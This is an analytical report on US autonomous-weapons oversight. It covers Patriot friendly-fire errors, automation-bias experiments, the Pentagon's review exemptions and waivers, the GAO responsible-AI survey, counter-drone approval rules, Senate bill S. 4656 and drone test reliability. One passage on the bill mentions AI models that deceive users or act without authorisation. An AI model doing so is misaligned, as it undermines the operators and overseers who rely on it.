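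Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, investigated the shootdowns at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre. He blames the people who designed the system and trained its crews more than the operators. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training didn't cover this. Developers assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, and no one tested the assumption.

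Army training rewarded Patriot crews for completing fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Another cause of friendly fire, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), was that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

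Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very bad at this kind of work, because they can't stay alert for long when nothing happens and are slow to understand a situation they haven't been controlling. He had described these problems in a 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong. More automation also makes the job harder to learn, because the operator has to understand the machine well enough to know when it is wrong. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

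After the war, the Army added more oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question Patriot's labels. But when Hawley's team observed a test of new software and a new command post in 2006, crews still made similar friendly-fire errors far too often. In 2017, Hawley wrote that training had not become substantially longer.

Hawley would keep automatic modes because he thinks operators who insist on checking everything during a large salvo of ballistic missiles could let some through. He advises letting crews learn from experience when to trust the machine, and training them on difficult cases instead of routine ones.

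### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It leads people to miss problems that the machine doesn't report and to act on false reports.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for students without it. When it gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed the instruction about 65 per cent of the time. The task was civilian, but an operator with a veto does much the same job.

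*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which volunteers on a simulated drone mission saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked with a symbol as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. The volunteers said which it had been, heard a robot agree or disagree, and then decided whether to fire. The robot's advice was random, yet the volunteers changed their answers in most cases when it disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent in their first answers to about 50 per cent in their final ones, no better than guessing.

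Some of this deference was reasonable. A person who half-remembers a picture should give weight to a second opinion, and the volunteers had no good way to learn that the machine's was useless. But the result undermines the popular remedy of making operators record their own judgment before they see the machine's, because these volunteers did that and still deferred to the machine.

People's reliance on AI varies with how much they know about it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and gave them advice labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short course could therefore make operators worse at supervising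 a weapon, by teaching them just enough to make them overconfident in it.

None of these experiments tested trained crews in combat, who may be more careful, or less careful if they are tired and frightened. The findings are still consistent with what happened in 2003.

Automation bias also means that an operator's errors are not independent of the software's. Suppose software mislabels five aircraft in 100, and so does an operator working alone. If their errors were independent, the operator would catch 19 in 20 of the software's mistakes, and both would be wrong about only one aircraft in 400. But if the operator sees the software's label first and accepts 80 per cent of its mistakes, he will catch only one in five, and four wrong labels in every 100 will get past him.

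Before fielding a weapon, the Pentagon could measure how well its crew catches false targets. Testers could insert them into long, uneventful exercises and count how many the crew rejects and how many real threats it wrongly rejects. A crew that rejects only two in ten false targets is a weak safeguard, even if every member has a training certificate.

### When people make the mistake

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner was climbing along a civil air route and sending a civilian identification code. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded both facts, but crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them and sending a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

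The Navy's inquiry attributed the errors largely to stress and to "scenario fulfilment", in which people fit new information to what they already expect. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. That is much longer than the Tornado appeared on radar as a missile, but the extra time didn't help while the people around him were giving him wrong information.

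The *Vincennes* case is a good reason not to assume that a human decision is always safer. A simple rule against firing at a climbing aircraft that was sending a civilian code would have saved the Airbus. The case is a weaker argument for full automation, because a hostile pilot could exploit that rule by sending a civilian code. The ship's displays also contributed to the error, because they gave the aircraft's altitude in small numerical readouts that didn't show whether it was climbing or descending.

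Such errors have also occurred since the 1980s. According to the Defense Science Board, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery during the 2003 invasion of Iraq after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a friendly Super Hornet in December 2024, and that investigators blamed miscommunication and oversights.

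The effect of human supervision depends on the supervisor's role. A person who can start attacks can add mistakes of his own, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. Limiting him to a veto prevents this, although he can still stop a justified attack and let a missile through. A veto therefore suits cases where the software is good, there is time to use the veto, and missing a target does little harm. For a drone hunting launchers over farmland, where delay usually does little harm, it makes more sense to have a person choose the target and use the software to flag possible mistakes.

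### From choosing to monitoring

The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine anticipates a shift from people choosing targets to people monitoring AI that acts first. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine contrasts this with current systems, in which "a human initiates actions".

The doctrine warns the military against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix cautions that automation can't replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that AI enhances, but doesn't supply any.

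In response, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This is consistent with the doctrine if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes future practice. But the official did not promise that people will continue to choose targets, and the statement leaves the Pentagon to decide which decisions are "critical".

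The change would matter even if the same officer sat at the same screen. Today, a system that waits for her approval doesn't attack if she is distracted and does nothing. Under the arrangement the doctrine foresees, the attack could go ahead unless she intervened. The record of Patriot crews gives little reason to expect her to intervene reliably without much better training than they had.

Congress may try to settle the question through the annual defence bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Its effect would depend on what counts as authority. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 had authority over them but didn't know that the order would fire a missile.

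## Who approves a weapon and who checks compliance

A sailor can veto a bad shot only if the designers gave her enough time and a clear display, so someone has to check the design before the weapon is used in war. For most American weapons, the armed service that buys the weapon does this. The 2023 directive also requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons, except those in four exempt categories.

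### What senior reviewers check

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Pentagon's chief technology official, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest-ranking American officer. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, along with the Pentagon's acquisition chief. Any one of the three can stop the weapon by refusing to sign.

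The Department of Defense gives the reviewers a different checklist for each stage.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows it | Controls, training and doctrine have been shown to allow it |
| Time and area limits | The design keeps to them, or else stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
| Bystanders | The design and planned use account for risks to them | No separate item |
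| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security features are in place, and so is monitoring |
| Testing | Plans exist, and their rigour matches the possible harm | Tests cover realistic conditions, and engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

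The lack of a separate item on bystanders is odd, because the Army should know how often its hypothetical launcher-hunting drone mistakes tractors for launchers by the time the drone is ready for use. Reviewers only have to consider that error rate as part of the weapon's general test results.

For most programmes, formal development starts after a preliminary design review, so engineers can do research and build early prototypes without senior approval. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however the Pentagon bought it. A unit could take prototype drones to an exercise without fielding them, but it would need approval before keeping them ready for a real attack.

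A working group of lawyers, testers, AI officials and Joint Staff officers supports the reviewers. Its members must be government employees or serving military personnel. One seat belongs to the operational testing office, which lost about half its staff in 2025.

The service that owns the weapon has to submit it for review. In practice, the people who want the weapon will often be the first to judge whether it needs review. They can ask the working group for advice. Purchasing rules should require a written record of any claim that a weapon is exempt, but the directive doesn't name anyone outside the service who has to check that record.

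### The exemptions, applied to three weapons

Senior review isn't required for:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, or bases with people on them, by attacking equipment during fast or very heavy attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels by attacking equipment
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

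These exemptions for autonomous weapons don't cover a weapon that picks out people as targets. They can cover one that targets "materiel", the directive's word for equipment, which includes a tank or a speedboat even when it has a crew. An exempt weapon can therefore kill people when it works as intended.

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs a review. A "yes" to any question in the first four rows below means the weapon doesn't need one.

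| Question | Launcher-hunting drone | Gun on an uncrewed patrol boat | Jamming drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it only semi-autonomous, or does an earlier approval cover it? | No | No | No |
| Is it a supervised defence of people against a fast or heavy attack? | No | No | No |
| Is it a supervised defence of an uncrewed vehicle or vessel? | No | Yes | No |
| Does it only use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? | No | No | Yes |
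| Does it need senior review? | Yes, twice | No | No |

The launcher-hunting drone needs review because it searches for targets and destroys them. To use it later in forests or against supply trucks, the Army must get both approvals again if the change makes the drone "substantially differ" from the approved version. The directive doesn't define "substantially". If engineers retrain the neural network every fortnight, each version may be almost identical to the last, while the 26th is very different from the original. Officials should therefore compare each version with the one they approved rather than the previous one.

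An uncrewed patrol boat might have a gun that selects and fires at small boats that come too close, while a sailor on shore watches and can stop it. The 2012 directive had no exemption for defending uncrewed vessels. The 2023 directive added one, without requiring the attack to be fast or heavy. That omission is hard to justify. A ship's crew may die if their gun waits for permission, but with nobody aboard the Navy would lose only a boat, and defending it might kill fishermen.

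The exemption wouldn't apply if the Navy sent the boat out to hunt enemy vessels, because the gun would no longer be defending the boat. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption. But they could park the boat outside an enemy harbour and wait for something to approach, and it is much less clear whether that counts as defence.

The jamming drone needs no operator. It usually does little harm, though it could block an ambulance service's radio or jam a civilian airport's radar. The testing rules and a legal review still apply to it, as they do to the patrol boat's gun.

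### Waivers and the number of reviews

If there is an "urgent military need", any senior official involved in the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. The waiver covers the approvals and the checklists but not the separate testing rules, so the Army would still have to test a drone that skipped senior review.

The directive doesn't define urgency, set an expiry date for waivers or require a review once the emergency is over. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum is stricter about waivers that let an agency keep using a supplier that has repeatedly broken the administration's AI policy. It limits them to one year and requires a written report to two presidential advisers within 30 days. A waiver that lets an attack drone skip senior review should have at least those limits.

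The directive doesn't require the Pentagon to publish how many weapons it has reviewed, rejected or exempted by waiver. Congress gets some of this information through yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which the defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires until the end of 2029. A count of reviews would be hard to interpret by itself, because a low number could mean either that the military is developing few autonomous weapons or that officials are classing most of them as exempt.

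### The survey of ten AI projects

Little public information exists on whether Pentagon projects follow the department's own AI policies, but GAO released some in October 2026. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and added six "responsible AI" tenets in a 2021 memo. A 2022 plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, set out 64 tasks to put them into practice.

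GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The projects included weapons and tools that identify targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, gives three of the results:

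- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

A careful team should find risks, so the first result isn't necessarily bad. The other four teams may have had safer projects or may not have looked as hard. "Don't know" also doesn't mean "no", especially since some projects were at an early stage. Most of the officials said their teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

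The second result is ambiguous. KJZZ's wording could mean that some of a project's requirements conflicted with the tenets, while EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that no requirements matched them. A project with no matching requirements might still be safe, but its developers would not have been told to make it safe.

The Pentagon had 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, so ten projects are a small share of the total. If the ten had been a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12 to 74 per cent, or roughly 46 to 279 of the 378. But they came from selected parts of the department, so the true share may fall outside that range.

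The survey shows that the problem exists and is unlikely to be very rare. If one project in 20 had requirements out of line with the tenets, a random sample of ten would include four or more such projects only about once in 1,000 tries. But the survey can't show how many autonomous weapons break the directive, because several of the ten projects may not have been weapons.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and aren't a "department instruction". They have more force for weapons, because the directive requires AI in both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the 2022 plan, which is built on the tenets. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, officials must also confirm that a monitoring regime is in place. That requirement would apply even if one of the three officials who didn't know about monitoring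 was working on the weapon.

As of April 2026, the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the plan's 64 pieces of work, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Senior reviewers therefore have to check weapons against a plan that the Pentagon has only partly carried out.

The division responsible for the policy had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council where different parts of the Pentagon discuss responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap.

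GAO notes that the reorganisation also moved the Pentagon's AI chief, who since August 2025 has reported to the chief technology official instead of directly to the Deputy Secretary. The chief technology official also approves autonomous weapons before development. An AI chief with doubts about a drone might now have to raise them with a boss who wants it built, although the AI chief's office still has its own seat on the working group.

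The Pentagon agreed to give the council a formal charter and deal with the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, eight days after GAO published its findings.

### Treating delay as a risk

Hegseth thinks the greater danger is moving too slowly. In a January speech, he complained about committee cycles lasting months or years and said that the risks of delay "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". His memo of 28 September 2026 applies this view to weapons that shoot down or disable drones. ExecutiveGov lists its main changes:

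- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Lawyers should review a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need.
- Officials will issue interim or conditional approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable.
- An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation.
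- If an official doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

The memo doesn't change the rules on when troops may use these weapons.

Many counter-drone guns are exempt from senior review because they defend bases under supervision. The ordinary safety and legal reviews are therefore the main checks on them, so speeding up those reviews matters more than it would for a weapon that also needed approval from three senior officials.

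There is a good case for counting delay as a risk. Suppose enemy drones get past a base's defences once a month and kill two people each time, and a new gun would stop half of them. Delaying the gun by three months for a safety review would then lead to about three more deaths. Suppose also that the review has a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cause the gun to shoot down an aircraft. At a remote base, where the likely victim is a helicopter carrying four people, the review would save 0.4 lives on average, which doesn't justify the delay. At a base next to an airport, where the likely victim is an airliner carrying 150 people, the review would save 15 lives on average, which does.

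An interim approval might let the base beside the airport use the gun while engineers finish the review, but only against objects below 100 metres and away from the runway. This works only if the approval has an end date and somebody enforces its conditions.

The rule against repeated reviews also makes sense when the use is the same. Two services shouldn't spend months testing one gun for identical desert bases. But the same gun might behave differently at a base with busy civilian air traffic, and an official under pressure may still treat that as the same use. Patriot's largely automatic operation was similarly a poor match for the crowded skies of 2003.

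The memo's ten-day limit may give a lawyer enough time to review a net fired from a shotgun. It is less likely to be enough for a system that uses a neural network to tell hostile drones from light aircraft, because the lawyer has to understand thousands of test results. The ten days start only once the lawyer has the necessary information, so whether they are enough depends largely on whether she feels free to ask for more information.

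The changes also affect officials' incentives. An official who refuses approval must explain the decision in writing and may have to answer to someone more senior. Approvals are also recorded, because Military Standard 882E requires an official to accept known risks formally, but they don't go to the task force for questioning. A fairer rule would require officials to record the expected harm from approving a weapon as well as the harm from waiting.

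Hegseth issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that it requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". She also links the memo to a recent surge in unauthorised drone flights over American bases, which helps explain the urgency.

The corrections mostly concern lawyers' roles. The September version gave a deputy general counsel who handled drone programmes a role in coordinating reviews before fielding. The November version removes that role and sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

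### Who reviews safety in the new drone organisations

The deleted passage also described the task force as part of a new office for drones, the direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported that Hegseth had created the office by memo around the beginning of July. The manager oversees investment in drones and counter-drone weapons across the department. Without the deleted passage, it is unclear from the edited memo whether the task force answers to the manager, although Vincent writes that the two work closely together.

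For counter-drone weapons, the services still carry out safety reviews and the task force coordinates them. For other drones, the 2023 directive leaves the services responsible for designing weapons, testing them and submitting them for senior review. Creating the portfolio manager doesn't by itself change those responsibilities.

Autonomous Warfare Command, the four-star headquarters that Hegseth proposed in September, may complicate weapon approval and compliance checks. It would have "service-like authorities", and its planners intend to discuss purchasing powers with Congress by the end of 2026. They say Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary laws. Vincent reports that they want to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The milestones she lists cover career fields, legislation and guidance to the forces, but not safety reviews.

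The directive assigns design, testing and operator training to the services, the defence agencies and US Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment. Other combatant commands are mainly responsible for using weapons properly. If the new Autonomous Warfare Command buys its own drones, the department-wide testing rules will still cover them, but no clause will clearly require its commander to carry out the tests or submit a drone for senior review.

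The Pentagon could fix this by adding the command to the directive's list. Keeping safety reviewers outside the command would also help, because its mission is to build drones rapidly and cheaply. Representative Don Bacon complained at a hearing in May 2025 that the Pentagon often struggles with "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", and another headquarters is unlikely to improve that unless someone writes the responsibilities down.

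### Whether a supplier can judge reliability

Weapons makers can now build on private companies' general-purpose AI models. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is partly about whether such a company should have a say in how reliable its model needs to be.

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop a restriction on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI systems weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for any lawful purpose. It had already taken that position in its January AI strategy, which GAO describes as calling for models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications.

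The Pentagon's position on lawful use doesn't rebut Amodei's claim about reliability, because a lawful use can still be unreliable. But his claim was very general. A model might be reliable enough to control a jammer over an empty ocean and far too unreliable to choose targets in a town, and only tests of the particular weapon could establish whether the model is reliable enough for that use.

Trump's June memorandum bars suppliers from disabling AI systems that troops depend on and requires agencies to make sure that no company can materially modify one without government approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with this policy. Breaking Defense interprets the memorandum as aimed at Anthropic, but notes that its waivers would allow the National Security Agency to keep using the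 company's Claude Mythos model. A legal analysis on Mondaq predicts that the memorandum's principles will become contract requirements.

The rule on modifications helps keep weapons reliable. If a supplier could change a model without approval, the Army could end up using a system it hadn't tested. However, a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault will also have to wait for approval before fixing it, so the Pentagon needs a way to approve urgent repairs quickly.

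Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and where the model tends to fail, but the military knows more about the weapon, the mission and the enemy. It makes sense for officials accountable to the public to make the final decision, but they should want to hear a supplier's doubts first. The supplier may not raise them if it expects to lose its contracts for objecting.

Anthropic challenged the government's penalties against it in court. That litigation concerns how the government may treat a supplier, so even a final ruling wouldn't establish whether Claude is reliable enough for a weapon.

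### Putting the rules into law

The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, and Trump has ordered it to do so. A law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change, but doesn't let them block one. Several senators want Congress to set the rules itself. Senator Schiff's bill and Senator Kelly's amendment both concern human authority over lethal force.

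The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), Senator Gillibrand's bill S. 4656, would go much further than the directive. It would bar the Pentagon from developing, buying, fielding or using autonomous weapons, with a short list of exceptions that include supervised defence of bases and crewed vehicles, interception of surface-to-air missiles, and non-lethal jamming. At least 30 days before fielding a weapon, the Secretary would have to certify to Congress that it qualified for an exception and had passed realistic tests.

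Any other autonomous weapon would need a joint resolution of Congress naming the weapon and its mission, and the approval would expire after three years. The launcher-hunting drone would need such a resolution. So would the gun on the uncrewed patrol boat, because the bill leaves out the directive's exemption for defending uncrewed vessels. The jamming drone would need only a certificate.

The bill also covers some software that isn't part of a weapon. A senior official would have to approve AI that recommends targets for lethal operations and confirm that the Pentagon had done whatever testing was appropriate. This would address much of CSIS's concern, since a server that could mislabel a school as a barracks would need approval even if no one called it a weapon.

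Suppliers of the most important AI models would have to report theft, tampering and worrying behaviour. For example, they would have seven days to report that a model had deceived its users or acted without authorisation, unless they had already disclosed this. This would make it harder for a company to hide doubts about its model.

Some of the drafting needs work. The bill lists semi-autonomous weapons among the exceptions to its ban, although they aren't autonomous weapons. Read literally, it would require the Secretary to certify every new fire-and-forget missile to Congress. That would take officials a lot of time and do little for safety.

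The bill is also unclear about whether the Pentagon could build and test a prohibited weapon before Congress voted on it. The ban covers development, but the resolution would approve "operational deployment". The Secretary's request to Congress must explain why the military needs the weapon, what limits will apply and how its use would be lawful, but it doesn't have to include test results. A separate notice must summarise the tests, but it could arrive as late as 15 days before deployment, long after the vote. Members might have to decide whether to approve the launcher-hunting drone without knowing how often it attacks tractors by mistake.

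A law would be harder to weaken than a directive. An official who wanted to field a drone quickly couldn't waive the vote required by S. 4656, because the bill has no emergency exception. This is also its main military drawback. The bill limits debate and prevents a committee from holding up a resolution for more than 20 days, but both houses would still have to pass it. If an enemy began using a new kind of drone that only an autonomous weapon outside the bill's exceptions could stop, troops might have to wait several weeks for it. A short emergency waiver that expired automatically and required immediate notice to Congress would solve most of this problem.

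The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 2 June, three days before Trump signed his memorandum.

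## What trials and combat show about reliability

A buyer who is told that a drone hits the target 90 per cent of the time would want to know how many times testers tried it. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, nine hits in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate as low as 61 per cent, while 900 hits in 1,000 rule out anything below about 88 per cent. The buyer would also want to know what counted as a failure and what the test conditions were, such as the weather, the type of target and whether anyone was jamming the drone. If testers count only the drones that reached the target, the figures leave out those that never took off. The buyer would also want someone other than the manufacturer to have done the counting.

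A reliability figure is verified only when it passes all four tests. For an air-defence weapon, the number of attempts must include every friendly aircraft the weapon tracked and could have shot at, as well as the missiles it fired.

| Case | Attempts known? | Conditions stated? | Failure defined? | Independent count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy drone-boat tests, 2025 | No | In part | No | In part; the Navy ran the tests, but the results leaked |
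| Tests of Anduril's Altius drone | Only "hundreds" | In part | No | No; the total is the maker's |
| Stark's Virtus drone, autumn 2025 | Yes, 4 | In part | In part | Yes, but through leaks |
| Virtus and Helsing's HX-2 drone, December 2025 | No | In part | No | Yes, the German military |
| HX-2 in Kenya, 2025 | 15 uses, perhaps not all attacks | In part | No | In part |
| HX-2 in Ukraine | Yes, 14 | In part | No | Unclear |
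| Ukrainian drones with and without automatic guidance | No | No | No | In part |
| South African anti-aircraft gun, 2007 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| USS *Gettysburg*, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | No | In part | Yes | Investigation not public |
| Explosion in Bahrain, 2026 | No | In part | Disputed | Yes, outside researchers |
| F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, 2026 | No | No | Cause unknown | Investigation under way |

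No case meets all four criteria. The trials are weakest on conditions and the definition of failure. Investigators documented the two older accidents much better, but nobody has published how often the same weapons could have failed in the same way but did not.

### The Navy's drone boats

In July 2025 the US Navy tested autonomous boats off California. One stalled, Jeans reported for Reuters. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat ran into its side, went over its deck and landed in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage in which the moving boat hits a wave just before it rides up onto the drifting one.

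A few weeks earlier, the captain of a support boat went overboard during a separate test. The Pentagon later paused a contract with a supplier of the boats' software. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) attributes the accidents to software faults, communication failures and human error, and points to poor coordination between the boats' own systems and outside software.

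Earlier, in May, more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice, a control program made by the American company Anduril, stopped automatically because they weren't following their instructions. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* takes this account from the Wall Street Journal. razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* describes the boats as losing control and entering a fail-safe mode.

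The fail-safe arguably worked in May, since boats that no longer responded to commands stopped moving. But the July collision began with a stationary boat. Stopping at sea is safe only if the other boats can detect the stationary one and steer around it, so engineers need to test the fail-safe with the whole group, not just one boat at a time.

These tests covered navigation and control, not the choice of targets. The Navy doesn't appear to have published the number of test runs, and two serious accidents in 20 runs would be a far higher rate than two in 2,000.

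### Anduril and the argument that tests are meant to fail

Two of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry a warhead, also crashed during US Air Force tests in November 2025. One fell out of control from 2.4 kilometres and the other went into a spiral, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. In January 2025, one of the company's Ghost X reconnaissance helicopters crashed during US Army training in Germany. According to DroneXL (2025), Anduril blamed a rotor malfunction and said it had fixed the problem. However, an Army major said the helicopter still needed better power management in extreme cold. A mechanical failure also damaged the engine of Anduril's uncrewed fighter, the Fury, in a ground test in August 2025.

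Most of these are ordinary faults of new aircraft, and they provide little evidence about whether software can tell a tank from a tractor. An Altius that crashes has failed under the 2023 directive's definition, but if it hits nobody, the result is a lost drone, not an unintended engagement.

Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, told Reuters that the incidents were isolated examples from hundreds of tests, and that "test failures are a natural – and intentional – part" of improving a system. She added that the Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours.

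Prior is right about how engineers find faults. A company that never crashes a prototype probably isn't testing it hard enough, and a crash on a test range does far less harm than one in a war. But it is hard to use the same flights to measure reliability. If the company pushed the drone to its limits, the drone will have crashed more often than it would in normal use. If the company leaves those flights out, it may miss conditions that soldiers will meet. Testers can avoid the problem by deciding before each flight whether they are looking for faults or measuring reliability, and then counting every reliability flight, however it ends.

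The figure of 2,000 flying hours doesn't establish how reliable the Altius is, because Prior didn't say how many crashes occurred in that time. If there were exactly two, the drone would have crashed about once every 1,000 hours. The figure also doesn't show how often the drone found its target, or what else it might have attacked.

### Stark, Helsing and a hit rate that jumped

Stark and Helsing are German companies that make competing attack drones. Stark's Virtus uses AI to look for targets, so it can continue its mission when an enemy jams its radio. If it finds no target, it flies back.

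In autumn 2025, Stark's Virtus drones missed on all four strikes they attempted in front of British and German forces, as the Financial Times first reported. According to the Jerusalem Post, two of the misses were at a British exercise in Kenya, where one drone caught fire on impact after its battery malfunctioned, and two were in Germany. Insiders told Handelsblatt that Stark left the Kenyan range early because the tests were going so badly. In the German trial at Munster, one drone came down in woodland more than 150 metres from its target, according to DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025).

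Stark replied that it believes in "disciplined experimentation and rapid iteration". An unnamed source quoted in Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials* added that the company was still adapting the British and German versions, and that the system in Ukraine works differently, using a separate reconnaissance drone to find the target. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* makes the same defence at length, and notes that Helsing's first attack drone, the HF-1, had early problems in Ukraine before the company produced the HX-2.

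By December, however, General Carsten Breuer, Germany's most senior officer, put the probability of destroying a target above 90 per cent for both Virtus and Helsing's HX-2, UNITED24 Media reported. According to DroneXL (2026), the tests took place at the German army's Altmark training centre, and the two companies won orders worth roughly €300 million each in January.

Virtus almost certainly didn't have a 90 per cent hit rate under the same conditions in the autumn, because the chance of four misses in a row would then have been one in 10,000. Either the drone or the crews improved, or the later test was easier. Stark could well have fixed a faulty battery in two months, but moving the targets into the open would also raise the hit rate. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing the test conditions.

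The four misses were weak evidence that Virtus was useless, because a drone that hits half the time would miss four in a row in one of every 16 such trials. The December claim needs much more evidence. To support a hit rate above 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the German army would need 29 hits in 29 attempts, or 45 in 46. The number of attacks behind Breuer's figure doesn't appear to be public.

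Helsing's results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)*, drawing on the Financial Times, credits the company with five hits in the British trial and 17 in the German one. But Molinelli (2025), in *The British Army tests the Helsing HX-2 in Kenya*, counts 15 uses of the HX-2 at the Kenyan exercise. Assuming both counts cover the same exercise, the hit rate was 33 per cent if all 15 uses were attacks, and 100 per cent if only five were attacks and the rest were practice flights. Helsing says its trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya consistently gave a hit rate close to 100 per cent.

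Molinelli does report one detail in Helsing's favour. Company staff made only the first launch and Scottish infantry made the other 14, which is closer to how an army would use the drone than a demonstration by its builders.

An internal German military presentation dated 20 November 2025, which Bloomberg obtained, described Helsing HX-2 drones that failed to take off in field trials. Some also lacked the components for finding a target by camera, navigating towards it and steering automatically in the last part of the flight, according to The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues*. Helsing disputes that Ukraine paused its orders and objects that the story relied on an unverified document.

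The presentation, if genuine, raises two problems for calculating a hit rate. The first is whether to count drones that never launch. If a unit takes 20 drones into the field, five never leave the ground, and 12 of the other 15 hit their targets, the hit rate is 80 per cent of launches but only 60 per cent of drones. A salesman and a supply officer will probably quote different figures. The second problem is that hits and misses by drones without their automatic guidance provide no evidence about that guidance.

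### What anyone has measured in Ukraine

Many drones in Ukraine now have automatic terminal guidance. A pilot picks a target on the screen, and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where hills and jammers often cut the radio link. Such a drone is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition because a person chose the target.

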